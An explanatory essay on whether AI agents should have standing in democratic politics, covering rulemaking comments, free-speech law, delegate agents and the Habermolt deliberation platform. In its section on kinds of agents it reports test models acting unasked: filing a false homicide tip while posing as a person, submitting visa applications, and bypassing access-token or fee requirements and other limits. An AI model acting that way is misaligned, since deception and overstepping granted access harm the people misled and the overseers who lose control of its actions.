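# Should AI agents have standing in democratic politics?

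## What political standing is, and what AI agents can now do

Political standing is a recognised claim to take part in a community's collective decisions. It ranges from having a letter read to having a vote, and people have different amounts of it. For example, a sixteen-year-old may write to a senator but not vote for one. An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email and web forms. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Whether AI agents should have political standing became a practical question in the mid-2020s, when companies began to release agents that can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations, make payments and post in online discussions.

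Suppose a retired machinist in Ohio tells an agent to watch for federal proposals that affect his savings and to speak up for him. The agent finds a Labor Department proposal on how retirement plans must disclose their fees. It writes a four-paragraph comment explaining why disclosing fees in a footnote on page nine of a statement doesn't help him, then submits it under his name. He learns about the comment a week later from a confirmation email.

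The comment to the Labor Department is probably best described as his, although he never saw the words and might not agree with all of them. The agent chose the rule, the argument and the day, but it has no savings to protect, and the company that built the model didn't know the proposal existed. That description is harder to defend if he later disowns part of the comment, and it also matters how much influence the comment can have once the department receives it.

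### The forms of standing

The weakest form of political standing is sending a message to the government. The First Amendment protects the right to petition, but the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about college instructors in Minnesota, that the rights to speak and petition do not require policymakers to listen.

Having a message considered is a step up, and US federal law provides for it mainly in rulemaking. Under a procedure known as notice and comment, an agency that wants to issue a regulation must usually publish a proposal, take comments from the public and answer the significant ones. The Administrative Procedure Act, as published by the National Archives, requires the agency to let "interested persons" submit data, views or arguments and to consider what is relevant in them. Any interested person may also petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

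Being counted means adding one to a tally of support or opposition. Some tallies have legal force. In roughly half the states, enough signatures put a measure on the ballot, and only registered voters may sign. Giving or spending money comes next, then a seat in a deliberation, such as a jury or advisory committee, where participants exchange reasons before somebody decides. A vote is a share in the decision itself, and office is the power to decide for others.

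This order ranks the claims by how much they bind other people, not by how much influence they give. A billionaire's advertising may sway an election more than any single ballot does, but only the ballot binds others, because officials must count it.

| Form of standing | Adult citizens | Resident foreigners | Minors | Corporations | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Able to, with no right of their own |
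| Having it considered in rulemaking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Being counted | Yes | In comment counts, not ballot petitions | In comment counts, not ballot petitions | In comment counts, not ballot petitions | Filings raise comment counts; no claim to do so |
| Giving or spending money | Yes, within limits | Permanent residents yes, most others no | Yes, if the money and the decision are their own | Independent advertising yes, gifts to federal candidates no | No claim of their own |
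| Seat in a deliberation | Yes, including juries | Some advisory bodies, no juries | Rarely, no juries | Through human representatives | No recognised seat |
| Voting in federal elections | Yes, with some exclusions for criminal convictions | No | No | No | No |
| Elected federal office | Yes, with minimum ages | No | No | No | No |

Other countries have different rules. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections, Austria and Brazil let people vote at sixteen, and Canada bars corporations from giving to federal parties. The table shows one country's choices, some fairly recent.

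The entry is "unsettled" because the Act's definition of a person includes individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations, but does not list software. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that works on administrative procedure, advised agencies on what it called computer-generated comments, whose substance comes from software and not from humans. It warned that such comments might raise legal issues because the Act refers to "interested persons". But it also recommended that an agency relying on a comment it knows to be computer-generated should disclose this when it publishes the final rule, which would make no sense if agencies had to ignore the contents of such comments.

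The Conference adopted its text in June 2021, well before chatbots were in common use, and its definition fits the machinist's case badly. His comment meets the definition because software produced its substance, yet it plainly comes from an interested person. The legal doubt is strongest for comments that have no such person behind them.

### Being heard and being counted

A park agency proposes to close a boat ramp from November to March because it believes nobody uses the ramp in winter. A volunteer rescue crew comments that it launches there whenever the river floods. One such comment is enough to inform the agency. A second would offer mild confirmation, and a fiftieth would only add to the agency's reading. Now suppose 10,000 people sign a statement asking the agency to keep the ramp open. The agency learns nothing about the river from them, but it learns roughly how many people care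 enough to sign. That count is useful only if 10,000 people actually signed.

The rescue crew wants to be heard, meaning to have its reasons considered, while the signatories want to be counted. If an AI agent wrote the crew's comment, the crew still launches from the ramp, and an official can call to check that. But if an agent invented 9,900 of the signatures, the count is no longer useful.

Authorship does matter to being heard when a comment is testimony. The Administrative Conference noted that a false name lowers a comment's value, especially when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge. A comment from a made-up rescue crew is worse than no comment, because the agency might believe it. But the merit of an argument that the closure dates contradict the agency's own flood records doesn't depend on who, or what, wrote it.

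Agents can also make genuine signatures less informative. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) lists among the benefits of political participation that it lets people send costly signals of commitment. Signing a petition takes a minute, and writing a letter perhaps an evening. An agent that signs on its principal's standing instructions reduces that effort to almost nothing. Ten thousand authorised signatures from real people would then be weaker evidence of how much they care than the same number was before.

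On paper, American rulemaking lets people be heard but does not count how many take each side. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies take comments, states that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often outweighs a thousand form letters. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider volume. The Administrative Conference expressly left open what weight, if any, the number of comments should carry.

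People count the comments anyway. Marcum and Paine grant that a high total can serve as a social barometer, though they worry that it masks the few comments with information an agency could use. Until September 2026 the total was also very easy to fake. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a box on the comment form that asked how many people an attached file represented. The site accepted any figure from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the public total. When they tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket (the online file for a proposed rule), the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

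The same total had already misled reporters, who cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal about federal grants. The true figure was a little over 164,000, which is still very large. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. The inflated total gave no argument more weight under the Act, but it did affect news coverage, which politicians read.

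Officials can also count comments instead of hearing what people have to say. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, while the Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. This sorting is harmless if someone then reads the comments. If officials look only at the totals, the rescue crew's comment counts only as one vote against closing the ramp.

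### Three kinds of agent

How far an act belongs to the principal depends on how much of it the principal decided. The case is fairly easy when an agent drafts a text and a person reads it and sends it. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* defends individual comments that use wording supplied by advocacy groups, arguing that companies pay professionals to draft theirs and that what matters is whether the comment conveys the person's own views. The same reasoning covers wording supplied by software, provided the person has really read it, which someone who approves forty drafts in a minute has not done.

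An instructed agent acts alone under a general instruction, as the machinist's did. He chose the goal and the agent chose nearly everything else.

An uninstructed agent acts on a matter that nobody has told it anything about. This happened several times in 2026. As The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a model built by Anthropic was running a test on randomly selected websites in July when it reached a public site for tips about unsolved killings. It filed a false tip, presenting itself as someone who might know about the case. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

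In other tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), agents filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when the filings came to light. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times's description of the agents as "acting on their own". That description fits both the false homicide tip and the visa applications, though people had set up the tests and given the models access to the web. None of these filings was political, but a form for commenting on a rule is much shorter than a visa application, and Anthropic's review listed the White House among the organisations affected by its models' unintended actions.

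These labels apply to acts, so the same software can draft a letter, file a comment under a standing instruction and do something nobody asked for, all in one day. Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish task-autonomy, the ability to carry out a given task without supervision, from role-autonomy, which includes choosing the tasks. They treat the distinction as a continuum, and the machinist's agent is somewhere in the middle, since it was given a job but picked the rule on its own.

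As of December 2026, a good commercial agent can run the machinist's whole errand without help. It can find a proposed rule, read several hundred pages of supporting analysis, write an argument that fits both the rule and its principal's circumstances, and submit it. It can also write to every member of a legislative committee in different words, make a donation through an account its principal has connected, and take part in an online deliberation. Thousands of copies can do all this in parallel, cheaply.

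The gap that Lazar and Cuéllar described in 2025, between what agents could do and what they could do reliably, has narrowed but not closed. Besides filing forms, Anthropic's models had exploited basic coding flaws, got around requirements for access tokens or fees, and used short web addresses to evade other limits. The company switched off internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

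### Ability, legal personality and moral status

Political standing depends on what a community recognises, so an AI agent's ability to file something is no evidence that it has a claim to do so. Software filed twenty visa applications with the State Department, but nobody concludes that it was owed a decision on them.

Political standing is easy to confuse with legal personhood and moral status. A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a company that can own a warehouse and owe money on it. New Zealand has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person since 2017. An entity has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, regardless of the law.

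Any of these can exist without the others. A newborn has moral status and legal personality but cannot vote. Most people think a dog has moral status, but the law treats it as property. A corporation is a legal person that may comment on rules and pay for political advertising, though hardly anyone believes it can suffer. Under the Act, even a loose neighbourhood association may comment, whether or not its state regards it as a legal person. So evidence that an AI system was conscious would not settle whether it should vote, and officials might still have reason to read what it files even if it was not conscious.

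Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, make a version of this separation central to their work. They detach rights for AI agents from moral personhood, sentience and consciousness, and set out four other routes to them:

- The law of agency, under which one party acts for another, might extend to software.
- Agents may become so embedded in social life that the law has to make their actions legible in terms of responsibility and liability.
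- Agents may have capacities that justify rights independently, such as helping large groups to coordinate.
- Rights for agents might act as a counterweight to the companies that control them.

Su and Teo also address the objections that such rights would dilute human rights, that they would multiply without limit, and that legal duties alone could serve the same purpose. But they discuss rights in general, and a right to have a contract honoured would not include a right to vote. An argument for political standing must also explain why the entity should share in decisions that bind everyone else.

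### Five views and three disputes

There are five main positions on whether agents should have that share.

- Agents are tools, and whatever standing there is belongs to the people who use them.
- Agents are delegates, which may state and weigh opinions in a deliberation for citizens who are absent.
- Agents could become members of the political community, or at least denizens, settled residents with secure rights but without full citizenship.
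- Agents are something like corporations, artificial bodies to which the law can grant some political rights and refuse others.
- Agents are outsiders, because democratic politics is something human beings should do for themselves.

Some of the disagreement is about principle, and evidence won't settle it, but much of it depends on facts and design. One question is how automated comments have already affected public consultations. If agencies have mostly coped, the case for keeping agents out has to rest on something other than damage. Another is whether officials can tell who is behind a submission. The view that agents are tools depends on this, because an agency can do little with a user's standing if it cannot find the user. The last is who is responsible for what an agent does. This is fairly simple when the machinist reads and signs the draft, harder when he learns of it from an email,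 and very hard when nobody asked the agent to act.

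## The view that agents are tools and the standing belongs to their users

Those who see agents as tools think that a person who uses one to write to their senator has written to their senator. The agent gets words onto a page and into the right office, much as a pen and a stamp do, so the rights to petition and comment belong to the user, and nobody has to decide whether the software deserves rights of its own. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the American free speech organisation FIRE, places AI in a line with the printing press, the camera and the internet. Responsibility also belongs to the user. FIRE writes, "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard."

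If an AI agent is its user's tool, a restriction on the agent is a restriction on the user. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024) imagines a government that forbids people to use AI-generated text containing negative statements about the president. He argues that such a rule regulates a human being, that the AI is "the person's instrument", and that it is irrelevant who or what produced the words. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, puts the point more bluntly: "Attacks on AI-generated speech are attacks on you."

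A large part of this view's appeal is that it doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds. People who disagree about whether AI systems are conscious can still agree that a retired machinist may use one to complain about his pension fees.

An AI agent is more like a hired letter-writer than a pen, because it chooses arguments, finds evidence and sets the tone. People who could not write well have long paid others to do it, and a petition drafted by a scribe was still the customer's petition. But the customer could have the letter read back before sending it, and much of the disagreement about the tool view is over cases where users don't check what their agents write.

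### The argument from access

Anyone can comment on a federal regulation, but few people want to. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, describes the usual worry that companies with a lot at stake organise and comment, while the cost to everyone else is spread so thinly that hardly anyone bothers. Even people who know about a proposal may not know what a useful comment looks like. An AI system can turn a parent's view that fireworks frighten small children and pets into an orderly submission to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

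In *AI + 1A*, a TechFreedom paper, Barthold (2026) adds that AI "democratizes the ability to petition and organize" and helps people reach others across languages. A cleaner who reads English slowly and works nights could use it to learn in her own language what a proposed overtime rule would do to her pay, then respond in English. A ban on AI-written comments would hurt her far more than it would hurt a trade association with lawyers on retainer.

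This seems to me the best practical argument for the view.

It does depend on the user having something to tell the agency. In a Brookings test, a bare request for several paragraphs against a Labor Department proposal produced text comparable to a form letter, and ChatGPT argued the opposite position just as readily when asked. Current agents write much better than that, but they still can't report that a particular employer rounds down its cleaners' hours unless the cleaner mentions it. Trade associations can use the same agents, so the gap between them and the cleaner may not shrink.

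The view also conflicts with some official advice. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, advises agencies to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately where feasible. An agency that followed this strictly would separate the cleaner's comment from one that a law firm wrote for her employer, even if she had checked every line.

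### How the law treats a comment

The Administrative Procedure Act fits the tool view fairly well. Its notice-and-comment procedure has exceptions, including for general statements of policy and for cases where the agency has good cause to skip it (text published by the National Archives). Where the procedure applies, the requirement that commenters be "interested persons" is easy to meet, and agencies do not make them prove that a rule affects them.

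The Act's definition of a person does not include software, but this is consistent with the tool view, in which the person is the user. The Act also does not require people to write their own comments. According to the Brookings paper, a comment qualifies if a person submitted it, "no matter who or what drafted it".

The Act requires only a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. The duty to answer significant comments comes from the courts, and the Supreme Court restated it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington limited the duty to points that, if true, would bear on the decision and call for a change in the rule. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignores such a point. The Labor Department could therefore have to answer a cleaner's evidence about rounded hours, but not ten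 thousand messages saying only "I oppose this."

The law doesn't treat comments as votes because an agency is supposed to weigh the factors set out in a statute. If Congress orders an agency to set a limit that protects public health, the popularity of the limit is usually irrelevant. According to a Brookings analysis, the laws governing these decisions generally do not call for agencies to consider public opinion, or even allow it. Commenters also aren't a representative sample of the public. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson disagrees with this approach and gives mass comments more weight.

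A law under which agencies judge comments by their content suits people who write with software, but it also makes the user less important than the tool view implies. If the agency cares only about whether the point about rounded hours is correct, it could learn just as much from a comment that no human sent. The user's standing would then explain why the agency must deal with the comment, but not why the comment is worth reading.

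### The right to petition

The constitutional right to petition is broader than the right to comment but gives the petitioner less. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that policymakers need not listen. Instructors had challenged a state law under which public colleges discussed policy with their faculty only through designated representatives. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the majority opinion upholding the law, according to the Free Speech Center's *Minnesota Board for Community Colleges v. Knight*.

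A law against using AI to write to Congress would restrict what citizens may say to their government, and the user would have a strong First Amendment claim against it. A rule limiting each person to one comment per docket would be much easier to defend under *Knight*, because it would limit a procedure that Congress created and can change. But an agency would still be discriminating by viewpoint if it accepted AI-written comments that favoured its proposals and rejected those that opposed them.

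Defenders of the tool view sometimes infer too quickly that the right to speak includes a right to have the agency process whatever an AI agent sends. The Constitution supports only the right to speak. The right to have filings processed comes from the Act, and Congress could attach conditions to it, such as requiring a human to confirm each filing.

### Whether AI output is anyone's speech

American lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI-generated text, and those who think it does rely on the rights of three parties.

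Users are the simplest case, because a person who adopts words as her own is speaking even if someone else wrote them. This is why signing a petition counts as expression.

Barthold argues that AI companies have a claim as well. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive, and Barthold thinks a company does something similar when it selects training data and sets guardrails. This argument may help a company fight regulation, but it is a problem for the tool view. If the output expresses the company's editorial choices, then a comment written by its model is partly the company's speech, and half a million users who think they are speaking for themselves may all be passing on the same slant, which an ordinary tool such as a pen would not add. A defender could reply that newspapers and lawyers also shape what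 people tell their representatives. They do, but no single newspaper drafts the letters people send.

Readers and listeners have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold concludes from this and similar cases that the public may receive ideas from any source. Sunstein also relies on listeners' rights, citing the case of a Belgian Marxist whom the government kept out of the United States. The Marxist had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Court recognised that the American academics who had invited him had rights at stake.

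The argument from listeners' rights is probably the strongest one against censoring AI output, but it gives little support to political standing for AI agents. It protects a citizen who wants to read what an agent has written. A government agency that receives a comment is also a listener, but under *Knight* the Constitution does not require it to listen.

The main scholarly opponent, Salib (2024), denies that AI outputs are protected speech and warns that protecting them could block safety laws. Salib argues that an AI system's answer to a question is no more the asker's own speech than another person's answer would be. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot's reply on a screen, but much less so once the user has read the reply, agreed with it and sent it to the Labor Department under her own name.

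Courts have said little so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, refused to dismiss it. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

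Conway doubted whether any human had made an expressive choice. The mother's lawyers argued that there is no speech without a person as speaker, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. They cited a 1983 case in which an appeals court rejected the idea that Blackie the Talking Cat had free speech rights, and Blackie's owners had to get a business licence. Barthold thinks the search for a human choice is hopeless, because Jackson Pollock did not choose where each drop of paint would land and nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings.

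The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, says the court "punted" and argues that many chatbot outputs are protected. The same defence is at issue in a federal suit by a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Both suits concern harm to users or bystanders, and a judge could rule for the families without casting doubt on a citizen's right to send an AI-written letter to Congress.

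The ruling that most helps the tool view concerns computer access, not free speech. Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, over a browser assistant that shops for users through their own Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes Amazon's complaint that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. A district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but the federal appeals court for the western states vacated it in August. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers.

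The judges reached that conclusion by reading a statutory list of individuals, companies and associations that closely resembles the one in the Administrative Procedure Act. They stressed that they were deciding only what "access" meant on the facts before them, not creating a legal regime for AI agents. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog McCarthy was writing on, expects courts to look more closely at what the companies themselves do, and thinks a provider could cross a line that is not yet clear and become the legally relevant actor.

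### Three users

Suppose the cleaner asks an agent for a draft, corrects the paragraph about her hours, cuts a claim she can't vouch for and sends the rest. The comment is hers, and Sunstein's word "instrument" fits the agent. She might still miss a fact the agent invented. Regulations.gov warns that knowingly making a materially false statement in a comment is a federal offence, but an honest user who trusted a made-up study has not done so knowingly. The agency has to check the study, as it should with any comment.

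A second user runs a campaign against night flights at a cargo airport. She has an agent write 500 comments in different words, skims a few and approves them all. If she files them all under her own name, she has made one argument 500 times, and the agency owes her one answer. If she files them for 500 members who agreed to the message, each member can fairly claim to be a commenter, much like people who sign a form letter. If she invents the names, she commits fraud, and people who hold the tool view firmly agree.

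Even when members are willing, the variations are meant to make 500 people who support one text look like 500 people who each sat down and thought about night flights. The Administrative Conference suggests that organisers instead file a single comment with many signatures, which would accurately show the agency how many people support it. The agency uses software to group comments with similar wording, but differently worded versions may escape the grouping, and staff may then have to read every one to find that it contains nothing new. The Brookings piece notes that advocates who want to slow a rule down might welcome the delay.

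Defenders can answer that the organiser is still speaking and that the agency should fix its procedure. Barthold would be wary of capping comments at one per person in a docket, and quotes the Supreme Court's rule that government may not restrict some speakers to enhance the relative voice of others. But that rule is about public debate at large. The cap would apply to everyone, whatever their view, and everyone could still make their argument.

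The machinist from Ohio is the hardest of these cases, because he never saw the text. He told his agent to speak up about his savings, and it wrote that a footnote on page nine of his statement doesn't help him. Barthold would find enough human involvement here. Barthold's standard is that "some human choice exists somewhere along the chain", even a long way up, and the machinist's instruction is not very far up.

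But that test was meant to decide whether the government may suppress a text, and it works less well for deciding whose opinion the text expresses. The Amazon ruling has the same limit. A user who tells an assistant to buy soap has decided what she wants, and the assistant only has to get it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI litigation, quotes the court's finding that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. The machinist also directed his agent, but his instructions didn't contain the opinion it sent. He may well agree with that opinion. If he doesn't, the Labor Department has a first-person statement that he doesn't believe.

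Sunstein acknowledges that restricting the speech of a robot that acts independently probably doesn't restrict its maker's speech, any more than silencing Frankenstein's monster would violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. The machinist's agent is less independent than that, and he is its user, not its maker. But the more an agent decides for itself, the harder it is to call the result its user's speech. If an agent files a comment nobody asked for, there is effectively no user whose speech it could be.

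One reply is that people often let others speak for them without checking what is said. Clients do not read everything their lawyers file, and members of a pensioners' association seldom see its comments. This is a good reply, but the association comments in its own name and does not claim that a particular member struggled with a particular footnote. An agent could do the same by stating that it acts for a retired machinist who wants simpler fee disclosures. The agency would then know that the machinist chose the goal but not the argument.

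Free speech groups may not welcome a rule that requires this. FIRE objects to laws that force people to label lawful AI-generated expression, and its slides for Kentucky lawmakers, *AI & the First Amendment* (Coleman, 2026), list a right to speak anonymously among the protections at stake. These groups have good reasons, since a label can become an excuse to ignore the comment. But the tool view assumes that a person is behind the text, and it becomes hard to apply if an agency may not ask who that person is.

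Another reply is to require users to read and confirm each comment before the agent sends it. This would take the machinist a few minutes and put him in the same position as the cleaner. But he would lose some of what he wanted, which was for the agent to look after his interests on days when he was not paying attention. For that he needs something closer to a representative than a tool.

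## The view that agents should deliberate for absent citizens

People who see agents as delegates would give the machinist from Ohio an AI agent to represent him. The agent would learn what he thinks, attend the consultations he has no time for, state his opinion there and rank it against other people's. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) calls this AI-delegated deliberation. In that account the agent has no perspective of its own, so the question of whether software might have interests that deserve a hearing doesn't arise.

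The idea predates the software that makes it practical. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) includes a short story in which every voter has a "voting avatar" with official authority to vote for them. The avatar of one voter, Sylvia, follows the debates and proposes a vote on each bill. When it warns her that a vote conflicts with something she argued a couple of months earlier, she ignores the warning. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) goes further and proposes that every citizen's agent vote on every piece of legislation, which would bring back direct democracy without requiring citizens to read the bills.

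### Scarce attention

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, starts from the fact that people already delegate. Citizens can't all fit in the chamber, so they elect representatives. They can express their preferences only coarsely, through a vote every few years on a bundle of issues and sometimes a yes or no on a ballot measure that someone else has worded. A personal proxy could convey far more about what its user wants. It would answer a new question itself if the user's past choices made the answer clear, and ask the user if they didn't. Ballots could then have hundreds of items, and a popular measure with one badly drafted clause could be reworded and voted on again without waiting years. The most radical version is a legislature of millions of proxies that call in their users on the issues those users care about most.

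Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, starts with local government, whose proceedings have large effects on people who lack the time to follow them. An agent that knew its user's preferences could attend a zoning hearing on a weekday afternoon, and the same arrangement could later extend to state and federal proceedings. Caputo also describes a more modest version, in which the agent only tells its user that something relevant is coming up. Caputo doubts that people would want to replace human participation completely, even if the agents were well aligned.

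The argument from access carries over to voting. Poorer people vote less, and if everyone had an equally good proxy, that gap might narrow.

The comparison with elected representatives has the same weakness as the one with a pensioners' association. A senator votes in the senator's own name and can lose the next election over that vote, whereas a personal agent speaks in the machinist's name and so can attribute to him a view he doesn't hold.

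### The case for helping people deliberate

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens deliberate but should not do it for them. Their four principles are that AI should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and inclusion, and augment active citizenship instead of substituting for it. An agent that deliberates in a citizen's place breaks the last principle. They object to this because deliberation changes the people who do it. Participants in deliberative forums learn facts, often moderate their views and become more willing to accept results they didn't want. Someone who sends an agent instead gets none of these benefits, and may over time become worse at forming opinions.

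They still want AI to do a lot in politics. It can summarise a long debate, translate, suggest a less insulting phrasing, or ask people questions until they have worked out why they believe something. *Agora* (2026) similarly uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish software that discovers agreement in what people have written from software that generates a statement of agreement. Suppose cleaners and café owners have both written that they could live with an overtime rule if it came in over a year. A program that points this out has discovered agreement, but one that invents a compromise neither group mentioned and reports it as common ground has only generated a statement of agreement.

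They also reject liquid democracy, a system in which voters may hand their votes to people they trust, who may pass them on. They report that delegation did worse in experiments than having everyone vote or letting unsure voters abstain. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews the theory. One result shows that no rule based on voters' local information can guarantee both that delegation sometimes helps and that it does no harm. Later work suggests that this worst case is unlikely in practice. But in experiments, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted.

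These findings apply only partly to personal agents. The machinist's agent should say what he would say rather than try to know better. The worry about concentration still applies, because one capable agent could collect delegations from a great many people.

The best answer to Enríquez and colleagues is that most people were never going to deliberate. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, say they don't want to replace anyone who already takes part, only to make deliberation possible where convening people has been too expensive. This is persuasive for notice and comment. Enríquez and colleagues complain that people in open comment periods broadcast their views without engaging with each other, so a person loses little civic education when an agent files a comment for them. The argument is much less persuasive for a citizens' assembly, where a hundred or so people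 spend several weekends arguing and giving a seat to an agent would waste it. Some people who would have gone to a zoning hearing will also send an agent instead once they have the option.

### How Habermolt works

Low and Duys tested the idea with the public through Habermolt, a website where agents debate for their users. Each agent first interviews its user about their views and chooses what to record in a plain text memory, which it consults in every debate.

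The user then sets a "heartbeat", which determines how often the agent looks for new debates. Each time, the agent reads the open debates and joins those where it judges it knows enough to represent its user. It writes a short opinion from memory, and the user doesn't have to know that the debate exists. The user can also send the agent to a particular debate, in which case the agent first interviews them on the topic.

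Each agent can read all the opinions, and it may propose a statement that it thinks the group could share. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. Suppose nine agents debate what a town should do with its swimming pool in winter, and rank three statements like this:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
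|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay open | Open at weekends | Close and run a bus |
| 3 | Open at weekends | Close and run a bus | Stay open |
| 2 | Close and run a bus | Stay open | Open at weekends |

Staying open beats weekends by six to three, weekends beat the bus by seven to two, and the bus beats staying open by five to four. Every option loses to another, so the pairwise results alone don't settle the choice. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. The chain from staying open to the bus, through weekends, has victories of six and seven, so its strength is six. The bus beats staying open directly with a strength of five, so staying open ranks above the bus. Staying open also ranks above weekends, because its direct win has a strength of six and the only chain back, through the bus, has a strength of five, so the pool stays open.

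Habermolt calls the winner a consensus statement, which is generous. Five of the nine agents in this example would rather have the bus.

Debates have no rounds, so a statement can arrive after agents have ranked the others. The platform puts the late statement in the middle of every existing ranking and recomputes the winner. Agents can move it when they next run, but until then the result includes preferences that neither the user nor the agent has formed.

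Users can edit anything at any time, including the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent has proposed. Since few people would think to look, the platform sends a weekly email. A language model scores the agent's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the email leads with the riskiest.

### What happened on Habermolt

By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To test whether the opinions reflected the users, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were. They used cosine similarity, which represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. The mean similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate,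 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

Agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so one company's model is probably not the cause. Longer memories didn't help either. Agents with longer user profiles wrote opinions that were very slightly more similar to the others in the debate (a correlation of 0.15).

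This evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may already have had more unusual views. Two users can also agree, and a model writing for both will use similar words. But an agent that drew heavily on what it knew about its user should have produced more distinctive opinions as it learned more. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own default view of the topic, though their test can't confirm it. If they are right, the 54 opinions in that debate partly repeated one model's view.

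Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, on ten debates, with two language models as judges. Both judges rated Habermolt's own method the most representative. Its statements beat a simple summary by a single model in 62% of decisive comparisons under one judge and 93% under the other. But they were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade representativeness against specificity. It is hard to tell how much representativeness is lost, because one judge preferred the specific statements to the simple summary 26% of the time and the other 87%. No human user judged any of the statements.

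The findings on correction weaken the case for delegates most. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. When users did correct something, the change mostly reached the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but opinions it had already filed in similar debates stayed the same. The more opinions an agent had filed, the more its user would have to find and fix by hand.

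Low and Duys write that they designed correction as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most. They suggest that people don't check on their agents when nothing depends on the result. That is probably part of the explanation, since Habermolt debates couldn't change anyone's pension. But people who delegate because they have little attention to spare will also have little for checking.

### Would the group have decided the same thing?

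A user may not care whether an agent makes the same remarks they would, as long as the group reaches the same outcome. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. It considers procedures that convert what people say into an outcome, and compares how much the participants can expect to like the outcome when the person takes part and when an agent takes their place. The agent is a good representative if the largest such gap is small, across all the procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration.

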